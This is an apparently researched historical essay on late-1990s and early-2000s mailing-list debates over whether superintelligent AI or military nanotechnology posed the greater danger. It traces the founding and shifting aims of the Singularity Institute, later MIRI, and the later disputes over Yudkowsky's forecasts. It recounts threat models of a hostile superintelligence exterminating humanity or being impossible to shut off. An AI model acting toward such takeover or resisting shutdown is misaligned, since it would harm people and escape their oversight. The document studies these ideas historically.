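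Fabulich's argument applies less well to weapons than to bridges, because a missile does not have to fit a site and one design will do for a million copies. Computers can also be copied from one design, and Clemmensen had argued in the essay reposted to SL4 in 2002 that if assemblers brought on the Singularity, they would do it through computing power first. So the modest factory that Hanson granted might be enough both for an arms race and for Yudkowsky's brute-force AI. But Hanson's figures suggest that the arms race would be slower than a simple doubling of machines implies, because an arsenal would still need much human labour.

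Yudkowsky conceded on 12 July 2000 that anything more complicated than raw diamond might require teams of engineers to assemble it painstakingly and watch for errors. Products might start at thousands or millions of dollars per gram, and prices might then fall tenfold every year or so. At that rate, they would take six to nine years to reach a dollar a kilo, the price he associated with a sudden arrival. Eleven months earlier, his timetable had put military attack goo three months after the first assembler. He called the slower arrival "probably good", but he still thought automated production of raw diamond would give a country superior fighter jets and, not long afterwards, mass-produced nuclear weapons.

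Bradbury was not impressed by the jets, because the United States already had the best fighters in the world and rarely used them, and diamond missiles could shoot down diamond aircraft. He asked where an aggressor would get the uranium and whether it could hide the effort from inspectors and satellites. He put the American lead in nanotechnology at 2 to 10 years and asked for a reason to think this would change. He also expected a shortage of engineers, since those the industry would need in 2010 were only entering high school when he wrote.

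These questions bear directly on whether there would be a war, unlike most of the thread. A long American lead might not prevent one, since it could tempt a rival nuclear power into the early strike that Yudkowsky feared. But slower progress also gives governments more time to reach an agreement. Yudkowsky's concession that nanotechnology would arrive gradually implied that the outcome would depend more on politics and less on engineering.

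### AI is the worse danger

The list member den Otter thought Yudkowsky had ranked the two dangers the wrong way round. In March 1999 he called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", whereas people facing a hostile Power, or superintelligence, would be like monkeys facing God. He argued that people could run from goo, hide from it or trick it. They could surround a base with inactive machines that looked like the enemy's, or wait in an Australian bunker while a spaceship grew. A superintelligence, however, would invent new attacks faster than anyone could invent defences. He expected a malevolent AI to kill everyone, while a nanowar might kill a great many people. In July he wrote that nanotechnology left "some room for error", so AI should be the last resort.

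Yudkowsky replied in August that he was worried about deliberately developed weapons, not goo, and that there was little more defence against those weapons than against a superintelligence. He asked what difference it made whether someone vaporised the planet or toasted it to charcoal. His question assumed that everyone would die either way, but den Otter had argued that some people would survive a nanowar. Five months later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky himself proposed survival stations in space.

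Den Otter wanted everyone in an uploading project to upload at the same moment, so that no one got a head start. Yudkowsky called this "bordering on the absurd". He argued that uploading would not reach the average person until 2060, so den Otter would have to hold off nanowar for 45 years and AI for 40. Den Otter answered that only the first wave of uploads mattered, and that it was due in 2040, which reduced the delays to 25 and 20 years. He added that by Yudkowsky's dates AI would come five years after nanotechnology, "ample time to wipe out civilization".

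In August den Otter pointed out a more serious flaw. Yudkowsky had written that virtually everything Drexler described would follow within a year of the first assembler, and den Otter asked why uploading would then take another 25 years. The timetable Yudkowsky posted the same day put uploading four years after the first assembler. If the assembler came in 2015, uploading would come in 2019, a year before his date for AI. This correction contradicted his claim that uploading would come too late and left him with the narrower claim that nobody would live through the four years.

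Yudkowsky had a better answer to the selfish version of den Otter's position. In March den Otter had said that any Power other than oneself was an unacceptable threat. Yudkowsky replied that if everyone reasoned like that, everyone would sabotage everyone else's projects, and the result would be a "snake-pit" with at most one winner among six billion people. Den Otter's plan to upload a group together partly avoids this, since the members have no reason to fight each other, but everyone outside the group would still have a reason to stop them.

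In the same post Yudkowsky concluded that a person's best chance of getting what they wanted was to create an AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile. He assumed that if AI Powers were hostile, human Powers almost certainly would be too. In that case only the first person to upload would survive, and nobody could have more than a one in a hundred chance of being that person. If Powers were friendly, the AI route was better because it was faster.

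Some invented numbers show that the conclusion does follow from these assumptions. Let h be the probability that Powers are hostile, and suppose that AI has a 0.3 chance of arriving before a fatal war and uploading a 0.1 chance. A person's chances of survival are then:

- AI first: 0.3 × (1 − h)
- Uploading first: 0.1 × (1 − h) + 0.1 × 0.01 × h

AI is the better choice unless h is above about 99.5%. This assumes that AIs and uploaded humans would either all be hostile or all be friendly, which would be true if a mind's goals followed from its intelligence, however it began. If a mind's goals depend on how it was made, AIs and uploaded humans could have different chances of being friendly. If uploaded humans have a separate 50% chance, uploading first is worth about 0.05, and AI is the better choice only if h is below about 83%. If den Otter was also right that people could survive nanotechnology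 long enough to upload, the two routes might be equally likely to be completed in time, and the threshold would drop to about 50%.

Yudkowsky later abandoned the view of intelligence that made the original assumption plausible. In a December 2004 SL4 post, he wrote that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. In 1999 he also valued the outcomes differently from most people. He told den Otter that his first allegiance was not to humanity, and that he wouldn't mind if AIs exterminated him because they no longer needed him to serve the goals he shared with them. People who would mind have more reason to worry about h.

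Clemmensen made a similar case for speed in the essay that SL4 members read again in January 2002. He argued that if the coming superintelligence is bad, delay is probably futile, and if it is good, its earlier arrival would save everyone who would die during a delay. He thought it was pointless to take time to design a good one, because another group would get there first or the design would make no difference. In his work on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky assumed that the design would make a difference. If it does, some delay can be justified even though people die in the meantime.

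### Nanotechnology without AI

John Marlow agreed that nanotechnology was the biggest risk he could see, but wanted it anyway. In January 2001 he told Yudkowsky that it offered "nearly limitless advantages" in return for the risk, while an AI cleverer than people offered "only certain disaster". Marlow had already dismissed Joy's idea of giving up the dangerous parts of both. He told another member, Michael Butler, in private correspondence that relinquishment was "clearly impossible", so there was no need to debate whether it was desirable. Butler (2001) posted the exchange in *Gray Goo discussion*.

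Marlow feared that military programmers might shape an AI in their own image, or that it might malfunction when nobody could shut it off. If it were nothing like a human, he thought, people could never know whether it was about to build them a utopia or exterminate them. He also thought that putting it in charge of nanotechnology would give it the best possible means of getting rid of everyone. He asked why people who wanted greater intelligence shouldn't raise their own instead.

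Yudkowsky replied that the world's networked computers were already powerful enough for an AI, so stopping progress would not be enough. Someone would have to move the whole world backwards and keep it there forever, or a later generation would face the same problem. Marlow objected that AI was a matter of quality, not quantity of computing, and in 2001 nobody could show that he was wrong. But even if he was right, the software would only take longer to write.

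The reply works against a permanent ban but does not show that a temporary halt would be useless, since the later generation might know more about how to build a safe AI. Marlow's position had a worse problem, because if nobody could stop nanotechnology, which at least needs a laboratory, it is hard to see who could stop people from writing programs. On the day of his exchange with Yudkowsky, he had also quoted a passage from *Engines of Creation* in which Drexler proposed to build active shields with "replicators and AI systems". The main defence against nanotechnology therefore depended on some form of the technology that Marlow wanted to leave undeveloped. By May he was describing himself as a promoter of nanotechnology who thought it would more likely "kill us all".

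Joy's position was more consistent, but he had to explain how anyone would enforce it. Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, argued that attempts to block nanotechnology would fail and would mostly slow down the responsible groups working on defences. Yudkowsky agreed that holding back would only help worse people, but he could not use the point about defences, because he believed that shields against military goo would never work, in which case slowing down their designers would do little harm.

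In 2000, Freitas had proposed an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life in non-biological hardware, with software simulations exempt. This was much narrower than relinquishment, but Yudkowsky still opposed it. He feared it would attract media attention and lead to a ban on all nanotechnology, and he thought voluntary guidelines from Foresight would be enough for the time being.

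Marlow also asked how likely the military was to seize an AI at the critical moment. Yudkowsky had predicted that the government would confiscate Zyvex's assembler, and he expected AI to avoid confiscation only because the "sharp snap" would leave officials no time to act.

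## How did the argument shape the Singularity Institute, and how has it been judged since?

### What the Plan asked for

In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, posted to the Extropians list on 1 September 1999, Yudkowsky asked who had founded the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, how they were incorporated and where their first money came from. He wrote that readers could guess why he was asking, but shouldn't take it as a promise. Four months later he published *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute.

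Yudkowsky thought the nanotechnology deadline ruled out an ordinary company. Founders have to accept a 90% chance of failure, and even if they succeeded, he wrote, "the planet will probably have fried" by the time the company went public. Investors would also insist on owning the software. He would rather have one paid programmer and a thousand volunteers than ten paid programmers, so he wanted the core of the AI to be open-source, with code that anyone could read, use and improve.

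He planned to attract the volunteers by creating an industry, starting with an AI that helped programmers find mistakes in their code. He expected companies to adopt it to save money and other businesses to grow up around it, as they had around the free operating system Linux. Every improvement in its ability to analyse code would also be a step towards an AI that could rewrite itself. He planned a new programming language, Flare, to go with it. He also considered patents in light of the deadline. An American patent lasted 20 years, so if somebody patented an algorithm that any mind needs, he expected nanowar to arrive before the patent ran out.

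Yudkowsky guessed that the institute would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. This would support two programmers, with one working on Flare and Yudkowsky himself on the AI. He did not expect two programmers to bring about the Singularity. He thought the institute would need $100 million to $1 billion to "even be able to beat the nanowar deadline", and he hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would provide it. The initial budget would therefore only establish an organisation that could seek this larger sum.

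In January 2000, Yudkowsky's worst fear was that the institute's board would lose its nerve when the AI was almost ready to run, or would demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", safety rules like those that govern robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. He wanted the engineers to make these decisions, and if the board interfered, they could take the open-source code and leave.

He also planned for losing the race. Besides the brute-force AI, which he thought the best preparation, he proposed several others:

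- **Survival stations in space.** They had to sustain life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a society, exist before military nanotechnology and stay out of the line of fire. Designing them in advance would shorten the wait after the first assembler. He put the survival of the species ahead of any individual's.
- **Emergency brain enhancement.** Nanodevices attached to neurons might make someone clever enough to write the AI or deal with the crisis. This needed medical nanotechnology, which he expected after the weapons, so people might have to cut corners on safety.
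- **Less corruptible people.** Volunteers would watch their own thoughts on a brain scanner and learn to notice when they were rationalising. A desperate government might then trust them with nanotechnology, though he called this "a fringe probability".
- **A time capsule.** If nuclear war came first, a record of AI techniques and computing hardware, kept in Australia or built to last a thousand years, might help AI win the next race.

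Several of these depended on getting nanotechnology early. Yudkowsky's answer was to make sure the people at Zyvex knew who he and his allies were.

### The founding in July 2000

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. This was about ten weeks after the Foresight gathering in Palo Alto. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had said he was "extremely reluctant" to act as founder and wanted to work on the AI. He signed himself "Research Fellow" in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which told the Extropians list that donations were now tax-deductible.

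Yudkowsky had already marked large parts of the Plan obsolete on 1 September 2000, five weeks after the institute's founding. The institute no longer intended to develop the AI as open source, and it might not need an AI industry. A private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. Yudkowsky explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. He cited the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he had rushed out in time for the Palo Alto gathering. The old Plan would be the fallback if the problem turned out to be harder. The institute began developing Flare in July 2001 and did not cancel it until 2003.

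On an introductory page of its website, archived in October 2000, the institute gave its best guess that its AI would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes the page in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a post that set off a long dispute.

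The Plan set 2005 to 2010 as a target, though Yudkowsky warned that this was "not the most likely date". Nine months later, the institute's best guess was roughly the same years. The new design gave him some reason for optimism, but nobody had built any of it.

### Was nanotechnology the reason?

As Garfinkel understands it, the fear of nanotechnology was "a substantial part of the justification" for the institute. The Plan supports this view, since one of its two opening aims is to outrace nanotechnology. There is less support in the institute's own statements. On its tax form, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A notice from Yudkowsky, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gives the long-term purpose as to "directly implement the Singularity". The notice does not mention nanotechnology,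 although Foresight's readers were the people most likely to respond to an argument about its dangers.

Yudkowsky was also pursuing AI before he began arguing that nanotechnology set a deadline for it. He published the first version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* in 1998, and his posts from January 1999 are the first in which he insists that AI must beat nanotechnology. His charter for his 1999 mailing list described its members as people who wanted the Singularity "as fast as possible", by whatever technology. The Plan also promises immortality and an end to the human condition.

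Yudkowsky separated the two motives in March 1999, when he told den Otter that, from an altruistic point of view, he didn't care whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years. He was in a hurry because the longer it took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first. Nanotechnology therefore explains the institute's urgency better than its existence. Yudkowsky would probably have tried to build an AI anyway, though perhaps not with a ten-year deadline.

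### From speed to safety

In June 2001 the institute published guidelines on Friendly AI and a long technical work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which described the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. It also analysed how an AI's psychology was likely to differ from a human's, and how far the designers could choose the differences. Yudkowsky now treated benevolence as an engineering problem, whereas eighteen months earlier he had worried about a board meddling with the design. The institute was also starting to promote Friendly AI to other projects, which would have been pointless if every superintelligence was bound to be kind.

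The full change took longer. Timelines dates Yudkowsky's "naturalistic awakening", when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, to between 2000 and 2003. In his SL4 post of 29 December 2004, he explained why he had earlier believed that it would. His parents and others had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and arguing against it had set him up to make the opposite mistake about AIs.

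By 2004 Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI was harder to build than one that didn't have to be Friendly. He missed the days when he believed he could "throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem". He would use only algorithms he understood, within a complete theory, and would avoid letting a program modify itself by random trial and error. These restrictions ruled out most of what had made a brute-force seed AI attractive.

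Yudkowsky still thought speed mattered, but he no longer wanted everyone working on AI to go faster. He wrote that someone had to build a Friendly AI before someone else "hacks together" a self-improving program that was not Friendly, which would be easier to build. In the Plan he had argued against sabotaging AI projects, but in 2004 he rebuked another AI developer for writing about how to attract investors without considering whether the human species would survive.

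The institute's official purpose changed more slowly. In 2007 it became to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI and to support other researchers. In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reduced its public outreach and concentrated on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Its purpose was now to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact. It listed building such an intelligence last among its activities, and only "as necessary".

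### Bostrom's version of the argument

Nick Bostrom made a more cautious case for the same order. On 12 May he sent the list *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2001), a paper he had just presented at a Foresight gathering and which a journal published in 2002. He argued that a profitable technology is probably impossible to ban completely, and that a single breach of a ban on destructive replicators could be fatal. But he thought people could influence which technologies came first by speeding up the protective ones and slowing down the dangerous ones, which he called "differential technological development".

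Bostrom thought superintelligence was especially worth speeding up, partly because, as Yudkowsky had argued to Marlow, humanity would have to face it anyway and nanotechnology would not make it safer. He added that an early superintelligence could advise on policy, and would shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences by greatly speeding up nanotechnology. The main exception he allowed was that people who thought it important to reach superintelligence by uploading might want nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier.

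His argument did not depend on Yudkowsky's claim that defence against military goo was impossible. If someone built an assembler before the defences were ready, he wanted an international coalition to restrict its use and, as a last resort, force unwilling countries to comply. He was also less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, who had put the chance of an existential disaster, from all causes, at 70% or more. He thought it would be misguided to put it below 25%.

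In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom repeated that superintelligence should preferably come before nanotechnology, but added that delay may be better if the risk from superintelligence falls as researchers learn how to control it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence built now has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Waiting lowers that to 40%, but nanotechnology then arrives first and brings its own 10% chance of disaster. The chance of survival is 50% without waiting and 54% with it (0.9 × 0.6). If nanotechnology's risk were 20%, waiting would give only 48%. The decision depends on how much safety research can achieve in the extra time, which Yudkowsky had hardly considered when he wrote the Plan.

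### The dispute over the track record

By 2022, Yudkowsky was saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel replied that people should not give this estimate more weight than those of others who had thought hard about the subject. He listed what he called cherry-picked examples of dramatic and overconfident predictions, beginning with one about nanotechnology and then the institute's hope of building an AI by about 2010.

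Garfinkel relied on the 1999 revision of "Staring into the Singularity", in which Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought deliberate misuse was a "virtual certainty". Garfinkel summarised this as a prediction of human extinction by default. That slightly overstates the passage he quotes, which also allows for repeated cycles of "nanowar-and-regrowth" that would need survivors. But the exaggeration is small, because Yudkowsky wrote in the Plan that without intervention he expected the world to end in destruction by nanotechnological weapons. Garfinkel could also have dated the belief later than 1999, since Yudkowsky still held it in January 2001, when he was 21 and the institute was six months old.

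One commenter compared the forecast to a silly high-school essay. Garfinkel answered that few people that age decide a new technology is about to kill everyone, then start an organisation and spend years working on the problem. He is right that this was much more than a school essay, even if nanotechnology was not the only reason for the organisation. But he conceded that he had not shown how to weigh the failed predictions against Yudkowsky's early insights, and that he should have explained how he chose his examples.

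The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole method. He argued that people who break new ground make more large claims than others, so "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He would correct Yudkowsky's estimates for overconfidence and still take his ideas very seriously. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered that the exact probabilities matter to anyone who has to divide money between causes. If AI were 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing deadly pandemics would be worth about a ten-thousandth of what it would be worth if AI posed no such risk. At 50%, it would be worth half as much. Ngo's argument is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but it gives little support for adopting his probabilities, which were Garfinkel's subject.

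Garfinkel also wrote that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these failures into account. But Yudkowsky had mentioned them in a 2021 dialogue, in which he mocked "a certain teenaged futurist" who had expected seed AI in 2020 and nanowar before 2015. His excuse was that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on forecasts, but he had done so himself by January 2000. In the Plan, he wrote that beliefs should be expressed in "curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties", and he gave a curve for nanotechnology that also turned out to be wrong.

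A later satire on the EA Forum, where Garfinkel had posted, pretended to revive the case for rushing to build Friendly AI. It multiplied 10^52 possible future lives by a 10^-40 chance of saving them, which gives a trillion lives. At $3,000 a life, the project would be worth $3 quadrillion, and the satire asked for $1 million a year. It fairly mocks arguments that rest on tiny probabilities, but Yudkowsky's did not. Any mistake in his argument was in his estimates that disaster was more likely than not and that a determined effort had a real chance of preventing it.

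The satire also attributes to him a forecast of at least a 70% chance of extinction from nanotechnology. But in March 1999 he wrote that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it", which leaves at least 70% for all kinds of failure combined. Nanowar was probably most of that, since he gave dates for it in the next sentence, but he never gave it a separate figure.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

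| Forecast | When made | Result by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology: even odds by 2010 | January 2000 | Nobody has built an assembler |
| Nanowar before 2015 | March 1999 | It has not happened |
| Seed AI far above human level in 2020 | March 1999 | It did not happen by 2020 |
| The institute's own superhuman AI, probably 2008 or 2010 | October 2000 | The institute never built one |

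The nanotechnology forecast was the least accurate. Yudkowsky had put a 95% chance on nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020. It had not arrived by 2020, and he had given that outcome at most a 5% chance. The CRNS condition does not excuse the forecast, because no rival technology had arrived by then either.

Work towards an assembler continued. In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle started a collaboration to build a "nanofactory" by placing carbon atoms on diamond, and hoped to have commercial machines by 2030. Nearly all its published work was theoretical. The one experimental group, at the University of Nottingham, began in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond surfaces, but obtained only a few images, which were too poor to show whether an atom had gone where it should. The group switched to silicon, where it managed to flip a tiny mechanical switch, and the collaboration faded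 in the early 2010s. The work had stalled long before anyone would have had to write the software for a weapon.

The AI forecast was also wrong, but by less. At the end of 2026, AI systems do much of programmers' work and a growing share of the research behind their own successors, although people still direct it. These systems are much closer to a seed AI than anything that existed in 2020. Companies built them without nanocomputers, by training large models with enormous amounts of data and computing power. The institute had expected the advance to come from a small private team with a new theory of the mind.
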